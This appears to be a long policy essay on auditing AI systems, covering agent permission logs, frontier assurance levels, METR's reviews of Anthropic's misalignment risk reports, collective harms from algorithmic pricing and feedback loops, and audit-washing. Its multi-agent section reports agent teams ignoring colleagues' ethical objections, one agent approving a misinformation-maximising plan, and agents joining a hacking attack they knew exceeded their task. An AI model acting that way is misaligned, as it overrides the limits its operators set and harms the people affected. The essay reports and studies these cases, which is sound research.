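|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a permission | A person approved that recipient and file before sending | Followed the policy |
| tx-23 | Shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but names no permission | Complete for the period, with no matching permission | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no permission | Lost for that hour when the firm moved its storage | Undecidable |

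Email tx-23 contradicts the claim about March, whatever the other records contain. To support the claim, the auditor would have to find a valid permission for every email that left the firm. If no email had broken the policy but the records for tx-31 were still missing, the verdict on March would be "undecidable", and the auditor would have to name the missing records.

Agents create some problems that are less common in audits of human staff. An agent often writes the only record of its own actions, so the auditor needs a second record that the agent does not control, such as the gateway's log. An approval has to cover the particular recipient and file, because a click on "confirm" does not show what the user was agreeing to. A valid digital signature shows that nobody altered a log's entries, but the log may still omit an email that the agent sent. Zhao and colleagues prove, under stated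 assumptions, that an auditor cannot support a claim of this kind if any of these conditions is missing.

This is the best answer to the argument that audits can refute but never confirm. A claim about March covers a fixed number of emails, unlike a claim about every application a hiring tool might receive, so an auditor with complete records can check them all. Regulators could make more claims checkable this way. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for many uses. But Zhao and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which records would settle which claims.

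However, this makes the claims narrow. Even with perfect records, the auditor cannot tell what the person who approved an email understood. Someone who approved 300 emails in an afternoon without opening any would satisfy the policy. Zhao and colleagues also treat some policies as only partly checkable, such as a rule that an agent must disclose no identifying information, because checking it means interpreting what each message reveals. A firm could therefore earn a fully supported verdict on its approvals while its agent sent documents that no careful person would have released.

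### Auditing the most advanced developers

People who worry about the most capable AI models want to know whether a company could cause a disaster, and narrow claims don't answer that question. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors address the broad question and grade their confidence in the answer. The proposal covers "frontier" developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. They argue that publishing information cannot be the whole solution, because some details would help thieves or competitors and others mean little to anyone but an expert. The public could rely on independent experts who had seen the confidential evidence, just as lenders rely on financial auditors instead of reading a company's ledgers themselves.

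The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing a system, for example for cyberattacks;
- a system behaving in ways its developer did not intend;
- theft of models or user data;
- social effects such as addiction to AI.

For each of these, auditors would check the company's own claims and compare its practices with its published policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions and how staff use unreleased models. An unreleased model can still cause harm if someone steals it or if it malfunctions while working on the company's own computers, and an audit that tested only public products would miss both dangers.

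Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation.

| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assurance mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best of current practice; recommended as a starting point for all frontier developers |
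| AAL-2 | More confidential evidence, less reliance on the company's statements, and a fuller view of company-wide risks | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a broader examination of systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues set demanding conditions. Auditors would have access to the inside of models, training methods, records of how the company uses its computing power, and staff. To protect secrets, some auditors might read sensitive material only on the company's premises. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and anyone moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new job. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a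 lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want funders to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They propose an oversight body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation, like the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

Every conclusion would come with the assumptions it depends on and would expire when they stopped being true. This is an improvement on a certificate because developers change their models and safeguards so often that a finding may be misleading within weeks.

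No existing audit can rule out that a company deceived its auditors, because only the top assurance level would do that and nobody yet knows how to reach it. Even an honest AAL-1 audit gives confidence only if the company told the truth about what the auditors could not check. Some of the proposal's 48 authors work for organisations that could carry out the audits, including METR, a research non-profit that evaluates leading AI models. These authors are well placed to know how much access auditors lack, but they also stand to gain from the plan.

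### Agreeing with a conclusion without being assured of it

METR's reviews of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how assurance works in practice. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One part dealt with misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low as of July, up from very low in its previous report.

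Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument that the models are safe enough as eight claims that an outsider can examine separately. They include the claims that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a known problem became serious. An argument that sets out a developer's reasons for thinking a system safe enough is much easier to audit than a bare statement that the system is safe.

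Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing. During Anthropic's checks, the reviewers altered some wording and clarified a few points but changed none of their conclusions. By the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, they had limited access on terms that favoured the company, but they told readers exactly what those terms were.

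The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or methods of training models to behave well. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe will not cause one, whatever its aims. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

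Jurkovic and colleagues nonetheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This matters more than any single gap in the evidence. If a company would have written much the same report about a dangerous model, the report gives little reason to believe that the actual model is safe, even if it is.

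METR's agreement was evidence about Anthropic's conclusion, but it was not an endorsement of the work Anthropic had offered in support. Similarly, a surveyor might think a house is probably sound because houses on that street almost never subside. If the owner then shows her an inspection report and she notices that the inspector never looked under the floor, the surveyor can still agree that the house is probably sound while refusing to rely on the inspection.

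METR's agreement depends on an argument from limited capabilities, which weakens with each more capable model. Once that argument fails, confidence has to come from safeguards, monitoring and tests for misalignment, which the reviewers doubted. The review therefore gives no reason to believe that the same conclusion will hold for next year's models.

METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the models. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including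 its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

The difficulty remained when METR had more access. In November, after seeing extensive confidential data, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers could not check most of the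 evidence behind them.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this kind of secrecy is a serious problem. Cotra contends that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that researchers have no settled way of measuring the risk. In Cotra's view, third parties should therefore spend less effort certifying claims and more producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then draw their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators were competent or too friendly to the company.

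Brundage and colleagues are right that some evidence has to stay confidential, and people can reasonably trust a financial auditor's opinion without seeing all the evidence behind it. But a financial auditor applies accounting rules that other accountants know, and a regulator can punish bad work. Nobody has written comparable rules for deciding whether a model is misaligned. An AI assessor has to make scientific judgements that other experts might dispute, so an opinion published without its evidence deserves less trust than a financial auditor's. For now, METR partly addresses this by publishing a table of the important evidence that marks what it could and could not discuss.

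## The case that auditing one system at a time misses collective effects

Critics who object to auditing one system at a time argue that every system could pass its audit while the systems together affect people in ways that nobody could justify. This could happen even if the auditors are honest, see everything they ask for and apply a sensible criterion. More access and more published evidence would therefore not answer the objection, though they would help someone judge whether one company's models are safe.

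### Three lenders and one algorithm

Suppose 100,000 people each apply to the same three lenders, and each lender rejects 10% of them. If the decisions are independent, so that one lender's rejection makes another's no more likely, the chance that all three reject a given person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and about 100 people get no loan. If the three lenders use the same algorithm with the same pass mark, they reject the same people, and 10,000 get no loan.

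| Number of lenders that reject the applicant | Applicants, if decisions are independent | Applicants, if all three use one algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72,900 | 90,000 |
| One | 24,300 | 0 |
| Two | 2,700 | 0 |
| All three | 100 | 10,000 |

The lenders make 30,000 rejections in total in both cases. An auditor who examined any one lender would find a 10% rejection rate and the same impact ratios in either case. White-box access to that lender's algorithm would not help the auditor tell the cases apart, because they differ only in what the other lenders do.

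Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of the difference. They call the problem outcome homogenisation, which means that the same people get the same bad outcome from many systems more often than independent errors would produce. The homogenisation ratio is the observed rate of rejection by everyone, divided by the rate expected if the decisions were independent:

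homogenisation ratio = 0.10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.001 = 100

The ratio is 1 when lenders' decisions are independent. It is also 1 for any single lender, because the observed and expected rates are then the same. So however good its data, an audit of one lender can't detect homogenisation.

The ratio shows how heavily rejections fall on the same people, but not how many people end up without a loan, so a regulator would want to know both numbers. If the three lenders each rejected half of all applicants with one algorithm, 50,000 people would get no loan. The ratio would be only 4, because 12,500 people would get no loan even if the lenders decided independently.

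A high ratio doesn't prove wrongdoing, either. Some applicants could not repay any loan, and three careful lenders working separately would all turn many of them down. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the harm depends on the circumstances. They argue that being refused one loan or job is tolerable if others are available, but that someone refused by every lender or employer can lose the chance to take part in society as an equal, an idea they draw from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. On this view, the 10,000 people refused by all three lenders have a complaint that the 24,300 people with a single rejection don't, even though no individual lender treated them worse.

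Three lenders with identical software are an extreme case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers in one field rely on the same algorithm or on closely related ones. A less extreme case would be lenders buying different products trained on the same data. Empirical results on how far such sharing homogenises outcomes are mixed so far, but the arithmetic shows that individual audits could not answer the question.

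### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The three lenders never respond to one another, but in other cases the harm arises because each system reacts to what the others do. The best-documented example is petrol in Germany, where AI software for setting prices became widely available in 2017. Its suppliers say it takes in costs, sales and competitors' prices, tries out prices and learns from the results. Competitors' prices are easy to get because German stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time since 2013. The authorities introduced this rule partly because they feared that stations were already avoiding competition.

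Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study how the software affected margins, the difference between what a station pays for fuel and what it charges. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in a summary with the same title:

1. No public record shows which stations use the software. The researchers therefore looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four habits changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, mostly in the summer of 2017.
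2. A station might have adopted the software when its business was changing anyway, for example under a better manager. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can help its stations pay for new technology, and its decision should not depend on the circumstances of one of them.
3. Margins might rise because the software forecasts demand well, and not because competition has weakened. Good forecasts should help a station whether or not it has rivals nearby, so the researchers compared stations that had local competitors with stations that had none.

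Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average. According to the published article, margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in markets with two or three stations they rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put the increase in those markets at almost 40%. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reported that margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, when both stations adopted, and did not change when only one did. The average effect in that version was 9% and about 30% of stations counted as adopters, so the estimates are sensitive to how the researchers identified the software. The pattern across markets was the same in both versions.

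The researchers also found a likely mechanism. Where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a rise. A price cut wins customers only until the rival matches it, so if the rival always matches it at once, cutting prices loses money and both stations do better by keeping them high. In the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that it had to learn this by trial and error.

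An auditor who examined one fuel station's pricing software would find a program that reads public prices and matches competitors' cuts, which most drivers would probably welcome. If the only nearby rival still set its prices by hand, the auditor would find no rise in margins. The same program could cost drivers money once that rival installed something similar. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries, a company that adopts such software on its own breaks no competition law. Competition authorities look for communication between companies, and there may be none here.

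The German evidence has weaknesses. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted AI pricing, could not see whether two competing stations used the same product, and knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company in the study. Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, had detailed data on which algorithm each Swedish station used and when. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This is good evidence that AI pricing does not raise margins everywhere. It doesn't contradict the German result, because with so few adopters, few Swedish stations are likely to have faced a rival that also used AI, and German margins did not rise either when an adopter's rival did not use AI.

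Competitors who buy the same product may also share information through its supplier. *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (Rico, 2026) describes a proposed class action against Marathon, Circle K and other companies. The plaintiffs allege that the companies gave their pricing decisions and confidential data to a system called Kalibrate, and that it discouraged them from undercutting one another. If a court agrees, the case would involve a conspiracy with identifiable members, which investigators know how to look for. The German case is harder for an auditor because margins could rise without any conspiracy.

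### When a system's advice becomes its data

Even a single system can have collective effects, because it changes the behaviour it later learns from. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a feedback loop. People make choices on a platform, the platform trains a model on those choices, the model's recommendations influence what people choose next, and the new choices become training data.

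Predictive policing software, which suggests where to send officers, shows how the loop can go wrong. Suppose that patrols would find ten crimes a week in either of two districts, but last year's records happen to show 105 crimes in the first and 100 in the second. If the software always sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, after ten weeks the records will show 205 crimes in the first district and still 100 in the second. The districts are equally safe, but one now appears to have twice as much crime. Ensign and colleagues simulated a more realistic version, in which the software ended up with a picture of crime that did not match the historical data. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, stresses that this can happen even if officers record crime accurately wherever they go. An auditor who checked in week ten would find no false entries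 in the records, and would find the software correctly choosing the district with more recorded crime.

A recommender system can get a perfect score in an audit of its accuracy and still worsen the feedback loop between its recommendations and users' choices. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which a system that predicted people's tastes perfectly made their interests degenerate quickly. Adding some randomness to users' choices and offering a wider range of items slowed this degeneration.

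People also adapt to systems that judge them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that people may change the features an algorithm uses to classify them, which gives its owner a reason to retrain it. Borrowers who learn that a lender's algorithm rewards a habit may take it up, whether or not it makes them better at repaying. An audit done before then would describe how the algorithm performed on borrowers who had not yet changed their behavior.

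To detect feedback, an auditor would need to follow the same people through several rounds, with records of what the system recommended, what they chose, and how the company retrained the model afterwards. Pedreschi and colleagues say that existing data typically cover only people's choices, and that platforms rarely release even those. A sock-puppet audit can record what a platform recommends, but it can't show how recommendations change people's tastes, because its accounts are automated and have none.

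For the same reason, nobody knows how large most of these effects are. Much of the evidence comes from simulations, which Pedreschi and colleagues admit depend on heavy assumptions. The policing example shows that a feedback loop can keep reinforcing itself under a simple rule. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that makes patrols less likely to return as the crimes they discover enter the data, which shows that a fairly small change might stop the loop. A city can't learn from either result whether its own software has the problem.

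### Harms too small to notice one at a time

Every car in a city may pass its emissions test while the air still makes people ill. No single car does measurable harm, so finding the problem requires measuring the air rather than inspecting each car more strictly.

Some effects of AI may accumulate in a similar way. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the fact that using them takes effort. Anyone could always have sent hundreds of comments to a government consultation, but few people had the time. With AI, it takes almost no time. Each comment might be polite, accurate and legal, and an auditor who tested the writing assistant would find that it had helped its users. The harm would fall on officials who could not read everything, and on people whose own comments went unread.

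A navigation app gives each driver a route that makes sense for one car, but it may send too many cars down the same road. In a traffic simulation that Pedreschi and colleagues describe, real-time navigation services could increase travel time and carbon emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a certain level. An auditor who checked each driver's directions could find them all reasonable.

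Small contributions can also add up within one person's use of a system. Großmann imagines a hacking group that can attack familiar software but does not understand its current target. An AI system explains how the target works, interprets logs and adapts existing code. Each answer might be acceptable by itself, because a legitimate engineer could ask the same question. An auditor who graded the answers individually would therefore pass all of them, even though together they might make the break-in possible.

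Rare failures also add up, and each one may be serious for the person involved. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice once in a million conversations, an auditor who ran ten thousand test conversations would almost certainly see none. But if the chatbot had a hundred million conversations a day, about a hundred people would receive dangerous advice daily. Each of them might think it was a freak mistake unless somebody collected their reports.

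Arguments from accumulation can prove too much, because almost any widely used product does some minor harm that looks large when multiplied by all its users. The consultation and hacking examples illustrate what could happen, but they don't measure what has happened. A critic who claims that a writing assistant is harming public consultations needs evidence of overwhelmed officials, just as a campaigner against car exhaust needs air quality readings.

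### Groups of AI agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, where agents respond to one another many times before a person sees the result. Developers still mostly test models one at a time. In 2026, several research groups examined whether good behaviour in a single agent carries over to a team.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main tests used its Claude Opus 4.1. In ten tasks, the agents acted as business consultants in situations that had led US federal agencies to take action against real companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and make more profit. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same goal through discriminatory lending and later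 paid more than $300 million in a settlement. The other two tasks were to write software that recommended news articles, where false stories attracted more views, and software that selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. When people rated 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing which came from teams, they gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1 and the single agents 0.72. Single agents more often refused to write a proposal, which raised their scores, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in the automated scores.

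Transcripts suggested two reasons. First, a managing agent divided the work into narrow pieces, and the instructions tended to leave out ethical limits. An agent given the whole problem considered who might suffer, but one asked only for a financial projection did not. Second, objections failed to spread. Some agents emailed ethical concerns to the others, who ignored them and then left the objectors off later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

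The gap varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in the news task. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams struggled with basics such as sending emails in the right format. The automated ethics score for the consulting proposals also measures conformity to a criterion, in this case one based on the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Shen and colleagues say explicitly that they did not try to settle what ethical behaviour by a team would be. Their result still refutes the assumption that a team must behave as well as its members do when tested alone.

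De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a simpler situation with no division of labour. They took 50 copies of a language model and gave each one of two opposing opinions. They then repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it what all the others thought, and asked which opinion it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted almost all the answers. If *m* is the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, the probability that an agent chooses A is

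P(A) = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, *h* is the model's own leaning towards A, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. If a model leans slightly towards A (*h* = 0.1) and conforms fairly strongly (β = 2), an agent in an evenly divided group picks A about 60% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, *m* is −0.8 and the probability falls to about 6%. The group then stays with B almost unanimously, although every member leans towards A.

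Real models behaved like this on some subjects but not others. Groups of agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however many agents started on the other side. When the subject was gender self-identification against classification by biological sex, a group that started evenly divided settled on self-identification, but one that started with 45 of 50 agents favouring classification by biological sex nearly always kept that position. Outsiders could exploit this by adding agents that never change position. When the researchers added 35 such agents, the group switched sides and did not switch back when those agents were removed.

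De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned whenever it holds the opposite of the model's default opinion, so a group that abandoned a bad default would count as misaligned too. The experiment is best read as evidence that an auditor cannot predict what fifty agents will do just from knowing what one prefers.

Großmann reviews both experiments and cautions that neither shows that the agents were perfectly well behaved to begin with. In an example from outside the laboratory, METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents took part in an attack that they had recognised as outside their intended task. In a passage Großmann quotes, one agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

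### Widening the audit

Defenders of auditing reply that auditors don't have to examine one system at a time. An audit needs a specific target, but the target could be a team of agents or a local market. Shen and colleagues tested whole teams with much the same methods that others use on single models, and a company could do this before deploying a team. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that if agents learn to cooperate to get around a safety filter, the platform hosting them can develop audits of the group.

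Regulators could also widen audits of pricing software. Clark and Ershov propose that competition authorities test it in simulated markets before companies use it, and flag any program that keeps prices high by punishing a competitor's price cuts. They also want a census of petrol stations' pricing software, which would show whether neighbouring stations use the same product. Bommasani and colleagues note that measuring homogenisation requires only black-box access. Kline and colleagues sent fictitious applications to 108 employers, and a similar study could in principle send the same applications to all three lenders and count the applicants whom every lender rejected. A high ratio might justify making the lenders reveal what their systems have in common.

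These replies show that collective effects are measurable. In the German petrol study, outside researchers detected the effect without inspecting any company's software, but they could do so only because the law had already put every station's prices in one place. Critics answer that normally no single organisation holds the data. Each lender knows whom it rejected but not what happened to those people elsewhere. Privacy rules may prevent anyone from linking the records, and an invented applicant has no credit history for a lender to check. Lenders may not even know that their suppliers used the same training data. Bommasani and colleagues suggest comparing groups where researchers can't link individuals. But in their own experiments homogenisation was consistently weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so group comparisons could miss much of the problem.

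The critics also argue that nobody is responsible for the combined effect. A study of a whole market may find harm without finding anyone who broke a rule. Responsibility is easiest to assign for a team of agents, because one company usually runs the team and can change it. It is harder to assign for the German stations, because each owner can say they set their own prices using public information.

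If one of the three lenders switched to an unrelated algorithm that also rejected 10% of applicants, the number of people with no loan would fall from 10,000 to about 1,000. The switch would cost that lender money and would not improve its own audit results. Any of the three could make the switch, and each could reasonably ask why another lender shouldn't do it instead.

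## The case that audits protect the organisations they examine

Wider audits would satisfy many critics who worry about collective effects. Other critics think more auditing could make matters worse. They argue that a company with a completed audit is harder to challenge than one without, even if the audit covered little and changed nothing.

### Checking the paperwork

The argument is older than AI auditing. By the 1990s auditors were examining medicine, teaching and environmental protection as well as company accounts. In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that audits could not easily deliver what people expected of them. Auditors cannot sit in every classroom, so they tend to check an organisation's own control procedures instead. Organisations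 respond by making their work easy to check, which can take priority over doing it well.

The employer with the interview tool is required to have a manager review its impact ratios. It could meet that requirement by holding a five-minute meeting each month and keeping minutes. Another employer might spend days phoning rejected applicants to find the tool's mistakes, but would still fail the requirement if nobody wrote anything down.

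In a 1994 article for The Independent, Power accepted that without strict outside checks there would be fraud and waste. But he objected that Britain had extended "a narrow conception of audit" too far and had let it displace other kinds of accountability, such as local and face-to-face ones.

Facebook's privacy reviews fit his description. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Facebook had to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years. Facebook itself chose the accounting firm PwC for the review covering 2015 to 2017, the Daily Herald reported. EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group, obtained a redacted copy, in which PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already harvested the personal data of 87 million users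 when PwC reached that conclusion.

PwC may have described the controls accurately. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu explain in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), published by the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, that assessments under FTC settlements compare a company with its own goals, not an outside standard. But people relied on the settlement for more than that. EPIC told Congress that FTC commissioners had presented it as protecting the privacy of hundreds of millions of users.

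### How audit-washing works

Goodman and Tréhu use the term "audit-washing" for using a weak or narrow audit to make a questionable system look approved. This can happen without anyone lying, when a law or a company calls for an audit but doesn't define who should conduct it, what it should cover, why, or by what standard. The client, who is paying, settles those questions with the auditor. People who hear only that an audit took place then take it as approval of the whole system.

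HireVue, which sells software that scores job candidates on video interviews and games, hired the consultancy ORCAA for an audit in 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) openly describes the audit's narrow scope. ORCAA examined only standard assessments for people early in their careers, leaving out those built for particular clients. It checked whether the software's scores matched those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but not whether high scorers went on to do the job better. It also accepted HireVue's word about which of the promised fixes were complete.

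Within the limits of its audit, ORCAA found that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue (2021) quoted this in a press release and said that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. According to Goodman and Tréhu, people had to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read the report on HireVue's website. Job applicants were therefore much more likely to see the press release than the caveats.

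The audit did some good. HireVue's software was setting aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to score. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because of very short answers. HireVue began using software to score short answers, which closed the gap, although ORCAA gave no figures on whether the affected candidates got more interviews.

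Some older HireVue models had also used candidates' facial movements, a feature the company had begun removing before the audit. The feature illustrates Sloane's warning, in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap*, that an audit can legitimise technology that rests on pseudoscience and should not exist. Equal scores for men and women would not show that facial movement reveals anything about a person's ability to do a job.

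*Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026), a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, focuses on the choice of metric. Dozens of fairness metrics exist, and a system often cannot satisfy all of them. For example, the interview tool could identify without error which applicants held a required licence and still fail the four-fifths rule. An auditor who depends on the client for work has a reason to favour a metric the client can pass. The company can then cite the result in court, reassure its staff and tell critics that experts have already looked into the matter, while the inequalities that shaped its data remain.

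The post offers little evidence of how often auditors give in to that pressure, and a law that fixes the metric in advance would leave them less room to do so. The post is more persuasive when it proposes that auditors use metrics only as thresholds for flagging clearly unacceptable systems, and never treat a good score as proof of fairness. Raji and colleagues reached much the same view from their tests of face-analysis products.

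An audit can also fail to protect the public when the auditors are severe. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit. The auditors' final report, published in July 2020, called the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them. Nobody could make the company do more, and it faced no consequences for ignoring the rest. Rashad Robinson, who led the campaign group Color of Change, compared the recommendations to "a road map without a vehicle". Calling this audit-washing stretches the term, because the auditors embarrassed their client in public.

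### The burden on outsiders

In *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, extends the criticism from particular audits to policy. It argues that a programme built around audits places the main burden on those with the fewest resources. Researchers and harmed communities have to find the problems, often without pay, while the company controls the data they need. In 2021, for example, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising.

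Audit rules meant to restrain the largest companies could protect them from competitors, because large companies bear the burden more easily. The rules usually require documents and tests and do not forbid anything, so a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Goodman and Tréhu, who support audits, concede that the expense may weigh more on smaller firms and new entrants. Microsoft, Google, IBM and others have also published their own auditing tools, which gives them influence over what people think an audit should involve.

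The AI Now Institute's most serious charge is that audits draw attention away from structural remedies, such as banning a practice or limiting a company's market power. Auditors typically look for bias or privacy breaches in a system the company has already decided to use. They seldom consider whether the system would be just even if it worked perfectly, or whether one company should have so much control over what people see.

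The AI Now Institute argues against making audits the centre of policy, but it does not reject every audit. It calls the work of journalists and independent researchers "pivotal", wants the law to protect them, and approves of regulators who inspect a company for breaches of a clear rule. The claim about displacement is harder to support. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and requires checks on others, so legislators can do both. But the US lawmakers who wanted to make audits a condition for approving facial recognition would have used them in place of a ban.

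### Who gains from a legal duty to audit

In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) examine the market for audits created by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. They expect the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) to benefit most. These firms have profited from such laws before. Two of the accountants they are named after helped write an 1868 British law that prescribed a form of railway accounts in which their firms specialised, and the firms then became major railway auditors.

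Terzis and colleagues point to several rules that favour the platforms and the big firms:

- **The benchmarks.** The platform writes the first version of the benchmarks for judging its own compliance. An auditor who wants better ones can say so in a conclusion of "positive with comments", which is still positive.
- **Independence.** Fees cannot depend on the result. But the final rules gained a sentence, absent from the draft, saying that firms that audit a platform's accounts should not be excluded. A firm could therefore put a valuable accounting contract at risk by criticising the same client's algorithms.
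- **Unexamined questions.** Auditors may leave out parts of the work if they explain why. Terzis and colleagues fear that they will skip effects on society, which are hard to measure, and still appear to give assurance about the whole platform.

The last rule could also encourage honesty, provided that a regulator follows up the gaps that auditors admit to.

The first DSA audits confirmed the prediction about the market. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the auditors of eight social media platforms: EY audited five, KPMG audited TikTok and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Only X chose a firm outside the Big Four, FTI Consulting. Many of the platforms already had relationships with their auditors, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*.

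X changed auditor after FTI Consulting, which had audited it, was relatively critical of it. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditor, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*. Such a switch would be expected if platforms can replace auditors who criticise them, but this is a single case, and X may have had other reasons.

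### Auditing who holds power

Some critics would change what auditors ask. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, warn of "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what a system should predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an audit of performance against that target gives the choice an air of authority. They cite a US health algorithm that predicted patients' costs competently when the purpose was to find those who needed care. They propose four questions, which would apply to the interview tool as follows:

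1. **Who defined the problem?** The auditor would find out who decided what the tool should predict, what alternatives the employer considered, and what would happen without it.
2. **Who controls the system?** The auditor would check whether the employer can test the vendor's model independently, and whether it can leave the vendor without losing its records.
3. **Who benefits, and who bears the errors?** The employer may save recruiters' time while applicants spend hours correcting mistakes.
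4. **Who can contest a decision?** The auditor would verify that a rejected applicant can correct the data, reach a person with authority and get a timely remedy.

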